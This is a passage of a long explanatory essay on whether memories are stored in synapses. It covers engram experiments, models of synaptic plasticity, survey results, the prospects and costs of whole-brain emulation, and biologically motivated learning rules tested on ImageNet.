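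Labelling cells over two days is imprecise. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* reports an experiment that labelled cells active at particular moments of training. Reactivating the labelled cells with light later made mice freeze if those cells had been active during the shock or while the mouse was freezing, but not if they had been active just before the shock. So the cells active during learning do not all contribute equally to the memory.

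These experiments link memories to groups of cells, but they don't yet provide evidence about synapses. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* points out that light acts on whole cells, which might only trigger recall from other cells that hold the information.

In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory tried to separate the effects of synapse strength from those of the pattern of connections. Immediately after training, the researchers gave mice a drug that blocks protein production. A day later, the mice's engram cells lacked the stronger inputs and extra spines found in untreated mice, and the mice froze much less when returned to the chamber. Yet when the researchers activated the engram cells with light, the treated mice froze as much as untreated ones. Engram cells in the dentate gyrus also remained more likely to connect to engram cells in CA3 than to other CA3 cells.

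*What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli et al., 2016), co-written by three of the experimenters, presents the idea that the pattern of connections stores a memory while strong synapses allow the animal to retrieve it. This revises the standard view without abandoning it, because a connection is still a synapse. In the experiment, light forces the cells to fire, so freezing shows that their outputs still lead to fear, but not how much the mouse remembers about the chamber.

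An engram can also survive ordinary forgetting. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice learned to fear a chamber at 17 days old, an age from which they normally forget such experiences. Shining light on the labelled engram cells still made the mice freeze when they were 63 days old.

### Molecules that wear out

Many synaptic proteins last only days. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, Cook (2026) says that nearly all large molecules in the body other than DNA are replaced within months. He repeats the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman's objection that most spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks. If half of the original spines disappeared every two weeks, only one in 67 million would remain after a year.

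The problem is less severe in the neocortex, where researchers have used microscopes to follow many individual spines in adult mice for months. A spine can also disappear without its connection being lost. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a finding that spines on hippocampal neurons disappear when the tissue is cooled and reappear in the same places when it warms up, so something other than the spines must preserve their locations.

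In 1984 Francis Crick suggested how a memory could outlast the molecules that store it. Suppose a strengthened synapse contains 100 molecules of an enzyme, each marked with a phosphate group, and the cell replaces a tenth of them every day. After 30 days only about four of the originals remain. But if marked molecules add phosphate to unmarked neighbours, each new molecule soon acquires the mark, and the number of marked molecules stays near 100. In a synapse with no marked molecules, new ones stay unmarked. The synapse therefore has two stable states and can stay in either one indefinitely, although chance could move it from one to the other if it contains very few of these molecules.

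Cook names two enzymes that might work this way, CaMKII and PKMζ. The evidence for PKMζ has been inconsistent. A drug meant to block it erased established memories in rats, but in 2013 two groups reported that mice without PKMζ could still learn and that the drug still affected them. In 2024 Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor and colleagues reported that a protein called KIBRA holds PKMζ at strengthened synapses. Separating the two proteins disrupted weeks-old memories in normal mice but not in mice without PKMζ. This is good evidence that PKMζ helps maintain memories in normal animals and that something else can replace it in animals that never had it.

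### Several timescales in one synapse

A molecular switch protects a synapse from the loss of its parts, but not from new learning. New memories soon overwrite old ones if synapses change easily, but leave only a faint trace if synapses are hard to change.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, calculated how much a better-designed synapse could help. They imagined an observer who can see every synapse and looks for one memory among many random, unrelated ones. The signal is the correlation between the synapses' present state and the changes that the memory originally caused, and the noise is the random variation due to other memories. The memory is lost once the ratio of signal to noise falls below 1. With N synapses the ratio starts at roughly √N, so the memory's lifetime depends on how fast it falls from there. Leaving out constants, the number of later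 memories that it can survive is:

| Decline after t later memories | 10 billion synapses | 100 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|
| e^−t (simple, easily changed synapses) | 12 | 16 |
| 1/t (the best earlier models) | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1/√t (Benna and Fusi) | 10 billion | 100 trillion |

A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Benna and Fusi estimate that its capacity could increase almost ten million times, slightly less than the table implies because the exact formula includes a logarithm. A decline slower than 1/√t would make the synaptic strengths grow without limit.

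To get this slow decline, they gave each synapse a chain of internal variables and compared them to beakers of liquid joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength. Strengthening adds liquid to it, weakening removes some, and the levels then even out along the chain:

rate of change of a level = (total flow from neighbouring beakers) / (area of the beaker)

where each flow is the width of the tube multiplied by the difference in level. Each beaker has twice the area of the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so levels change about four times more slowly with each step along the chain. If the synapse takes part in one memory a minute, ten beakers give a longest timescale of about four years, and twelve give 64 years.

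Liquid also flows back from later beakers to earlier ones, so a synapse's history affects how it responds to new learning. Suppose two synapses both have a strength of 1. One was strengthened only recently, so its second beaker is still at 0. The other was strengthened repeatedly, which raised its second beaker to 1. If the level in each first beaker then drops by 1.5, both strengths fall to −0.5. Ignoring the later beakers, the recently strengthened synapse settles at −0.17, while the other recovers to 0.5. A brain scan that recorded only the present strengths would miss this difference.

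The gain Benna and Fusi calculated is an upper estimate, because real memories overlap and no part of the brain can read every synapse. Their model synapses still work when the sizes of the beakers and tubes are far off, but capacity falls drastically if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. The beakers do not correspond to known molecules. The slowest beaker must hold its level for years, but it needs only two levels, which a molecular switch like the one Crick proposed could provide.

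Benna and Fusi suggest testing the theory by strengthening and weakening a synapse in random order about 1,000 times. If the theory is right, the correlation between the synapse's present and earlier strength should fall in proportion to the logarithm of the time between them. It should fall faster if the older models are right.

### From hippocampus to cortex

A brain could also preserve a memory by copying it elsewhere. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many from years before the operation. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus learns events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly so that new events do not overwrite old knowledge.

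Changes in engram cells fit this idea. According to *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, engram cells in the dentate gyrus gain spines soon after a mouse learns to fear a place, but the gain fades within two weeks. Engram cells in the prefrontal cortex gain spines more gradually and keep them for at least two weeks. Blocking the output of the dentate engram cells prevents the later gain in the cortex.

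Nobody has established whether the new cortical spines connect engram cells to one another. Consolidation would explain how a memory outlives its synapses in the hippocampus, but not how the synapses in the cortex could last for decades. Molecular switches might preserve them, or the brain might restore fading connections each time it replays the memory.

### Representational drift

Even when an animal's behaviour stays the same, the neurons that respond to a given place or smell can change over days or weeks. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues reported recordings from CA1 in mice that ran along a familiar track for more than a month. Only 15 to 25 per cent of the place cells active in one session were also active in any given other session, yet the cells that kept their place fields carried enough information to locate the mouse weeks later.

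A memory could survive drift if the changes in activity cancel out. Suppose a neuron adds up the activity of two others, with both weights at 1. On the first day their activities are 4 and 0, and a month later they are 1 and 3, so the total is still 4. If the second weight were 0.5, the total would fall to 2.5, and the receiving neuron would need some teaching signal to raise that weight. So for the memory to last, either drift must be confined to changes that don't affect later neurons' output, or those neurons must keep learning to compensate.

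This undermines the idea that each memory corresponds to a fixed set of weights, but not the idea that synapses store memories. Many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and the set present at any moment could contain the whole memory.

Drift seems to conflict with the engram experiments, in which the originally labelled cells still trigger recall days or weeks later. But those cells may keep their connections to the rest of the memory even if natural recall comes to rely on other cells. When The Transmitter asked eight researchers about this, all considered drift real, and none saw a simple choice between fixed synapses and shifting groups of cells. They disagreed about whether drift has a function. It may be an unavoidable result of replacing synapses, or it may help the brain update old memories.

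### Storage inside the cell

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) says that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing long-term memories, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks memories are stored elsewhere. Animals have to remember quantities and calculate with them. A desert ant that walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north can head straight for its nest, 50 metres away, so it must keep a record of distances and directions. Gallistel argues that a synaptic weight blends the effects of many experiences and cannot be read back as a number. He suggests that a molecule inside the neuron, perhaps RNA, stores numbers instead.

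His best evidence comes from the cerebellum. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues stimulated the parallel fibres leading to a ferret's Purkinje cell, and then its climbing fibre after a fixed delay of a few tenths of a second. After training, stimulating the parallel fibres alone made the cell pause its firing, and the pause was timed to the delay it had learned. The input was a steady train of pulses, so it did not indicate how much time had passed, and the timing persisted when the experimenters blocked nearby inhibitory cells. The Purkinje cell itself therefore seems to have learned the delay.

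This result is strong evidence against the idea that learning only makes synapses stronger or weaker, but it is less conclusive about where the delay is stored. The same group later found that the pause depends on a receptor for glutamate, so the mechanism could be near the synapse. Nobody has identified a molecule that holds the delay, or shown that such a mechanism can store other kinds of information for years. Groups of neurons can also represent distances and directions through their pattern of activity, so an ant may not need to store them as numbers in a molecule.

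David Glanzman's laboratory reported more direct evidence for RNA's role in storing memory in 2018. Sea slugs that received RNA from trained slugs stayed withdrawn longer after a touch, as the trained slugs did. However, this kind of learning is a general increase in sensitivity, which RNA could produce by making neurons more excitable, without carrying a specific memory.

Cook speculates that the machinery that reads DNA stores memories. He also describes the main difficulty for any store in the nucleus, which is that information would have to get there from the synapses during learning, and the nucleus would have to produce the right spikes within about a second during recall. A mixed theory in which synapses still handle recall avoids much of this difficulty. *A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory* simulates such a theory. The network loses its memory as its synapses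 decay, but epigenetic changes, which alter how a cell uses its genes, can compensate for the loss.

### A role for glia

Glia, the brain's main cells besides neurons, might also store information. Astrocytes, one type of glial cell, have fine branches that surround many synapses and can change how those synapses behave, so a single astrocyte could coordinate changes across many neurons. Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov have shown mathematically that a network with astrocytes could store many more memories than one with neurons alone.

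In 2024, Benjamin Deneen's laboratory labelled astrocytes that had been active while mice learned to fear a chamber. Activating these astrocytes later made the mice freeze in a different chamber, and deleting a gene from them impaired recall. These results show that particular astrocytes affect particular memories. But activating an astrocyte also excites nearby neurons, which may include engram cells. The astrocytes may therefore help with recall while the neurons store the content of the memory.

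### What neuroscientists think

Poo and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was a "clear consensus" that engrams lie in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim by surveying neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Responses came from 33 researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey. The response rates were only 12.1 and 7.3 per cent respectively, so the results may not represent the field, although the invitation did not reveal the specific questions.

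Most participants (70.5 per cent) agreed that the structural basis of long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. They agreed even less about how much detail a memory requires. Most thought that reading a memory would at least sometimes require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules. This is consistent with the majority view of storage if those molecules determine synaptic strength.

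Only 45.6 per cent of participants agreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules, would in principle be enough to read a specific memory, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43 per cent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Some participants may believe that the structure contains the information but that nobody could interpret it without observing the brain's activity.

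The survey also asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes brain tissue with chemicals before storing it at very low temperatures. Participants estimated the chance that a perfectly performed procedure would retain enough information in the brain to decode at least some long-term memories. Their median estimate was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so the median hides a division between sceptics and optimists. The memory researchers gave a median of 30 per cent and the COSYNE group 50 per cent, but there were so few memory researchers that the difference could easily be due to chance.

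Participants gave a median chance of 40 per cent that a preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories, using recordings of activity only from other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal's brain cells, the median rose to 62 per cent. They also estimated when someone would first emulate a member of each of three species:

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
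|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a small worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are informed guesses, since experts on how memory works are not necessarily good at predicting technology. The human dates are also imprecise because the survey offered only a few years to choose from, with none between 2095 and 2125.

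## What brain emulation needs to know about learning

The neuroscientists' dates for emulating a worm, a mouse and a person depend on what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it could not, because it would contain whatever trace the event had left.

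To build an emulation, researchers would need to scan a brain and also know how its parts behave. A scan could show which neurons connect and how large each synapse is, but not how a given type of neuron turns its input into spikes or how its synapses change afterwards. Each person would need a separate scan because everyone's wiring is different. The parts probably behave much more alike across people, so researchers might have to work out most of that behaviour only once. They already have good equations for how neurons produce spikes over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and years.

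This gap leads to an argument that emulation is a long way off:

1. A useful emulation must go on learning.
2. It can do so only if its synapses follow the right plasticity rules.
3. Nobody knows these rules, and a scan of a brain at one moment cannot reveal them.
4. Nobody will know them soon.

If all four premises are true, useful emulations are far off however quickly scanning improves.

### A copy that cannot learn

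Suppose engineers copied a human brain perfectly, except that no synapse in the copy could undergo a lasting change. Its neurons would still fire, so it could recognise its friends, speak and remember its childhood. It could also keep a new phone number in mind while some group of neurons stayed active, but it would forget the number once that activity stopped.

Henry Molaison was in a similar position after he lost much of his hippocampus. He could hold a conversation, but he forgot visitors within minutes of their leaving. The frozen copy would be worse off, because no part of it could change, while the rest of Molaison's brain still could. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days of practice, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before.

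If its synapses were frozen, the copy would also lose a way to correct the errors that any real scan will contain. Living neurons adjust their synapses to keep their firing within a normal range, and a copy that did the same might compensate for some of those errors.

A frozen copy could still be useful. Experimenters could feed it a sensory signal, then silence one type of neuron and run it again from the same starting state, which is impossible with an animal. They could study how a seizure spreads or what a drug does in its first few seconds. They could ask a copy of a person about her past, then reset it so that earlier interviews didn't affect later ones. The copy could also work from written notes, as people with amnesia do. Language models are useful despite a similar restriction, since their weights usually stay fixed during use and new information reaches them as text.

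But a frozen copy could not master a job that takes weeks to learn, or show how an illness gradually damages memory. Most people would also not consider it a way to go on living. The first premise is therefore true of an emulation meant to continue someone's life, but not of one meant as a laboratory instrument. Zanichelli and colleagues allow for these different purposes by rating models on how long they can keep learning, from not at all to seconds, days or years.

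### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* was the first animal to have its wiring mapped. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the connections of its 302 neurons after 15 years of work, most of it by hand. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that join two cells directly. Nobody has built a convincing emulation of the worm in the forty years since.

Zanichelli and colleagues explain much of what the map leaves out. The map combines data from several worms, and as many as half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Experimenters have measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels electrically, so modellers have to use measurements from other species. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can travel between neurons without crossing a synapse. In 2023 Randi and colleagues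 activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring.

OpenWorm, a collaborative project begun in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but learning is still a future goal. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, goes further by placing 136 detailed neurons in a simulated body with 96 muscles, where the body's movements affect what the neurons sense next. The model zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. It also predicts that a worm would have trouble moving forward without its synapses, gap junctions or neuron branches, but this is an easy test because most models would also perform worse with the same damage.

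BAAIWorm's builders used an optimisation program to choose synaptic strengths that made the model match recordings of real worms. These strengths stay fixed while the model runs, so its synapses don't change with experience. A real worm, by contrast, learns to avoid a smell that it has met alongside something harmful.

The worm is often cited, correctly, as proof that a connectome is not enough to emulate a brain. However, it provides little evidence about plasticity rules in particular, because modellers have not yet reproduced most of the worm's unlearned behaviour.

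### The fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had more success with a much larger brain. They built a model of 127,400 neurons from the connectome of a female fruit fly. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

rate of change of v = (g − v) / 20 milliseconds

rate of change of g = −g / 5 milliseconds

Here v is how far the neuron's voltage is above its resting level, and g is the input it is receiving. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g in each neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. An inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount per synapse. A neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts, and v then returns to zero.

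Suppose one neuron contacts another through 100 excitatory synapses. A single spike from the first neuron raises g in the second by 27.5 millivolts. About 9 milliseconds later, v peaks at 4.3 millivolts, which is too low to make the second neuron fire. If two such neurons spike together, their combined input would raise v to 8.7 millivolts, which is enough to make it fire.

The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and a program predicted from microscope images which neurons were inhibitory. The 0.275 millivolts was the only figure Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust. The others came from earlier experiments and models.

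When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make a fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 did. Four types that the model had not predicted also did.

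Across all the experiments, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions were correct. This makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most types of neuron do not move the feeding tube. Someone who guessed "no" for all 106 types tested would have been right 92 times. Excluding those tests, the model was right 84 per cent of the time, which is still impressive for something so simple. The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and experiments confirmed this. Researchers had thought that these neurons attracted flies to weak salt.

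The model did worst with inhibitory neurons. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is often no activity to inhibit. It also leaves out neuropeptides, which may explain why it was wrong about at least one type of neuron that matters for feeding.

The simulated fly's synapses cannot change either, because neither equation alters the effect of a synapse. The fly responds to its thousandth taste of sugar as it did to its first. This matters little for feeding and grooming, which flies can do without practice. The model's success therefore shows how far wiring can explain innate behaviour. Learned behaviour would be a harder test, and the fly may be the best animal for it. Experimenters know that dopamine weakens recently active synapses in the mushroom body, so modellers could add that rule and see whether the simulated fly learns to avoid a smell.

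### The mouse cortex

GeekWire, a technology news site, reported in November 2025 that researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle had simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation contained nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Computing one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds.

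So far this work has mainly tested computers. Its clearest prediction, which Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, shared with GeekWire, is that the Fugaku supercomputer could probably hold a model of a whole monkey brain. An Allen Institute animation shows the simulated cortex at rest. The model does not copy any particular brain, because its wiring comes from databases about cell types and connections rather than a synapse-by-synapse map of one mouse.

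The simulation includes no plasticity. Arkhipov said it also lacks detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how large groups of neurons behave. He also told GeekWire that a brain model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

Fugaku has enough memory to include plasticity in the simulation. If each synapse needed ten extra variables, as in Benna and Fusi's model, the whole simulation would need about another terabyte, or less than 7 megabytes for each of Fugaku's more than 158,000 computing nodes. Updating the variables would slow the simulation, but the bigger problem is that nobody knows which equations to use.

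Computing power is also ahead of wiring data at the human scale. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons from Fudan University in China. It used 14,000 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that can handle 100 trillion synapses, roughly the number in a human brain, but no one has mapped that many real synapses.

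### How accurate the rules have to be

An emulation might be capable of some kinds of learning with plasticity rules that are only nearly right, although the second premise is that it needs the right ones. In the earlier cursor example, the cursor still reached the target under the skewed rule because each correction was based on the error that remained. A copied brain might likewise get better at darts with a rule slightly different from the original's.

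Without such feedback, small mistakes can build up. If strengthening outweighed weakening in the copy by just 1 per cent a day, the average synapse would be 38 times too strong after a year. The copy would probably have had seizures long before that. Real brains have mechanisms that prevent this runaway growth, but an emulation would need accurate versions of them.

A copy could also learn successfully and still become a different person. Two learning rules might produce equally good dart players who remembered different things about their lessons. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories while leaving old ones largely intact, so even a modest chemical change can greatly affect what people retain. If engineers gave a copied brain an artificial rule such as feedback alignment, the result would emulate what the person knew but only simulate how she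 learned, which might be enough for an employer but perhaps not for the person or her family.

### What a scan can and cannot supply

A scan taken at one moment records the results of learning but not the process. If Benna and Fusi are right, the scan would have to measure more than the strength of each synapse.

A scan does not show how neurons fire either, yet Shiu and colleagues built a working model. Their connectome did not show how quickly a neuron's voltage decays, so they took a figure of about 20 milliseconds from earlier work on other flies. The builders of a human emulation could borrow plasticity rules in the same way, if someone had measured them. The scan would then only have to show which rule applies at each synapse and what state that synapse was in.

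Electron microscopes may not be able to tell apart synapses with different learning rules, because they show the shapes of synapses but very few of their molecules. Expansion microscopy is more promising. It swells brain tissue with a gel until fine details are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it lets researchers label particular proteins. If synapses with different rules contain different proteins, this kind of scan could distinguish them. The third premise, that a scan alone cannot reveal the rules, is therefore correct, but a scan combined with experiments on other brains might supply what an emulation needs.

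### Fitting the rules without a theory

Neuroscientists do not know the brain's plasticity rules or why following them improves behaviour. Of the two, an emulation strictly needs only the rules. If every synapse in the copy changed as it would have in the original, the copy would assign credit as the original does, even if nobody understood how. The lack of a theory of credit assignment is therefore not enough to show that emulation is far off.

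In principle, researchers could record the signals around many synapses, measure how each synapse changed and train a flexible formula to predict the changes. The searches for learning rules described earlier do this on a small scale. Doing it for a whole brain could take an enormous number of measurements. Suppose the change in one type of synapse depends on six signals, such as the firing of each neuron, the dendrite's voltage and the level of dopamine. With five levels of each signal, there are 15,625 combinations, and measuring each one 20 times would take more than 300,000 measurements. A smooth rule would take fewer measurements to learn, and modern microscopes can follow many synapses at once. But Jang and colleagues tested only four conditions and could not measure all of them precisely.

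Models of slow changes are especially hard to fit to data. A day of recording contains 86,400 one-second intervals but only 24 one-hour intervals, so it provides far fewer examples of a process that takes an hour than of one that takes a second. The methods that show every synapse in a block of tissue destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot use them to follow the same synapses from one day to the next.

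One worm study gives a rough idea of how much more data longer predictions need. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worms' future brain activity. The predictions stayed reasonably accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. For one kind of network, doubling the data divided the error by 1.57. From this, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. If the same trend continued, predicting an hour would require about 1.4 million worms. The trend might not continue that far, and experiments that activate chosen neurons would reveal more than passive recordings. Still, these networks predicted only activity, and an emulation that learns would also have to predict how the synapses change.

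With a theory, researchers would know which signals to record and so would need less data. Physiologists spent many years measuring the effects of spike timing before they discovered that a plateau potential could reshape a place cell within a few laps. A purely data-driven project could easily overlook an important signal in the same way, since it can only fit rules to the signals its designers thought to measure.

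The fourth premise is plausible for mammals but much less so for the fly, because the fly has far fewer neurons and experimenters can control many of its cell types individually. They also know part of the learning rule at one important set of synapses.

### What the 2025 report does and does not predict

Zanichelli and colleagues consider data a more fundamental limit than computing power. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. These recordings usually last minutes or hours, and most are too slow to catch individual spikes. Researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal, and even when they do, many different models can fit the recordings.

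The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sounds more optimistic. It says neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and larval zebrafish. The optimism comes partly from how the website defines a minimal brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and a variety of cell types, and it must work at the timescale of spikes. It doesn't have to include plasticity, so an emulation of a fly brain with fixed synapses could qualify.

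The optimistic forecast and the argument from missing rules can therefore both be correct. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that their report offers "only a glimpse" of plasticity, so it is weak evidence about when anyone will know the rules. Schons sets a stricter standard in his essay for Asimov Press. He says that a viable emulation must include changes in wiring caused by activity, and that no existing model has every component it needs. He still thinks the first emulations of simple animals such as flies or fish larvae could arrive "within years".

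Shiu and Arkhipov helped to build the fly and mouse models, and both co-wrote the 2025 report. Shiu also owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation, and Schons owns the company that coordinated the report. These ties don't make their evidence wrong, but they mean that the report's forecasts are not an outside assessment of the field.

### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to map every connection in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons by hand would then cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

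Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy and two other advances. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed protein labels that make neurons easier to trace by giving them distinct colours, and Google's PATHFINDER software uses AI to speed up the correction of tracing errors.

Dividing the totals by the number of neurons puts his estimate in context. The first two figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the mouse figures assume 70 million neurons.

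| Connectome | Neurons | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | about 300 | $16,500 |
| Larval zebrafish, recent projects | about 100,000 | about $100 |
| Mouse, Wellcome estimate | 70 million | $100 to $300 |
| Mouse, Schons's estimate | 70 million | $1.40 |

Schons therefore predicts a cost about 70 times lower than the best recent projects have achieved, for neurons that are larger and more complex. The field's history makes a fall of this size believable, but no one has mapped a mouse brain at that price. According to Schons, PATHFINDER can process about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres would take 6.5 million hours. If a person had to supervise each of those hours, wages of only $15 an hour would use up nearly the whole $100 million. The estimate probably depends on software that needs much less supervision.

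Mapping smaller brains is becoming more routine. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's central nervous system, including its brain, made by the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that the male map has more than 300 million synaptic connections. The female map that Shiu and colleagues used has about 50 million. Male and female brains are unlikely to differ sixfold in their number of synapses, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two projects detected and counted them. This matters for any model that bases a connection's strength on its synapse count.

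A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At $1.40 per neuron, mapping a whole human brain would cost about $120 billion. The images would fill more than a zettabyte, or a trillion gigabytes. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail so far is about one cubic millimetre.

### When an emulation might arrive

Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, "likely in the next few decades". The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125. The forecasters probably had different standards in mind. Someone who would accept a copy that cannot learn should give an earlier date than someone who expects it to learn.

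The argument from missing rules gives good reason to expect a human emulation that learns like the original to arrive well after a frozen one, but it does not establish how long after. Scanning a human brain and measuring the rules of its synapses are both unsolved problems, and researchers can work on them at the same time. If the scan takes fifty years and the rules take forty, the lack of rules will not delay emulation.

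Some researchers are instead pursuing a digital twin, a model of one person's brain that they keep updating with new measurements. Because the person's own brain does the learning, the twin might not need learning rules while that person is alive. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, who argue that a twin's accuracy depends on how much of the living brain researchers can keep measuring, not just on the number of simulated neurons. They describe current models as largely static and consider a full synaptic map of a human brain far beyond present technology and budgets. A twin would also stop matching the person's brain as it changed once the measurements stopped, so it would need its own learning rules to keep learning after the person's death.

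The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports the largest recent project of this kind, which Stanford University announced on 2 November 2026. Over five years, its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people and use the data to train an AI model. They will use functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, which cannot detect individual synapses, so the recordings could not show which plasticity rules the synapses follow. The model could predict a great deal about brain activity, but it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

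## How biologically motivated learning rules perform in machines

Researchers can't yet check a proposed learning rule against every synapse in a brain, but they can train an artificial network with it and measure how well the network learns. They usually test the rule on image classification and compare the results with those of backpropagation. Most of the rules described earlier do well on small images of handwritten digits, so only harder tasks show clear differences between them.

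### The ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its difficulty helped convince researchers to take backpropagation seriously, first as engineering and then as a possible model of the brain. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested biologically motivated learning rules on ImageNet, and believed they were the first to do so. Their main network had seven layers in which each neuron received input from a small patch of the previous layer, followed by an output layer. In the convolutional networks that engineers use, neurons with different input patches share the same weights. Real neurons have no known way to do this, so the researchers gave each neuron its own weights.

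| Learning method | First guess correct |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, shared weights | 36.1% |
| Backpropagation | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 6.9% |
| Target propagation, with backpropagation for one layer | 1.7% |
| Target propagation alone | 0.7% |
| Guessing at random | 0.1% |

Some of these rules had come close to backpropagation on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, but none did on ImageNet. The backpropagation scores there are also low, because a network without shared weights needs so much memory that the researchers had to shrink it.

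The researchers had a partial explanation for target propagation's poor results. The method works backwards from the correct label, which is the same for every picture of a given kind of dog, so the targets contain little information about the particular picture. When the researchers gave the CIFAR-10 network 512 extra outputs that carried random features of each picture, its accuracy improved substantially. They cautioned that better tuning might also improve the results on ImageNet.

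Later that year, *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (2018) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It added a rule called sign-symmetry, in which each backward weight has the same sign as its forward counterpart but can differ in size. In the three-neuron chain, this would push the first weight in the right direction whether the second weight was 2 or −2. But the brain would still need some way to keep the signs matched, which is a milder form of the weight transport problem.

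### Predictive coding in very deep networks

Predictive coding has since made the clearest progress. For years it worked only in networks of a few layers, but Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of up to 128 layers, reaching about 98 per cent accuracy on the digits and 89 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. They kept the learning rule but divided each layer's contribution by an amount that depends on the network's width and depth. This stops activity from shrinking to nothing or growing out of control as it passes through the layers. Their networks also had skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged.

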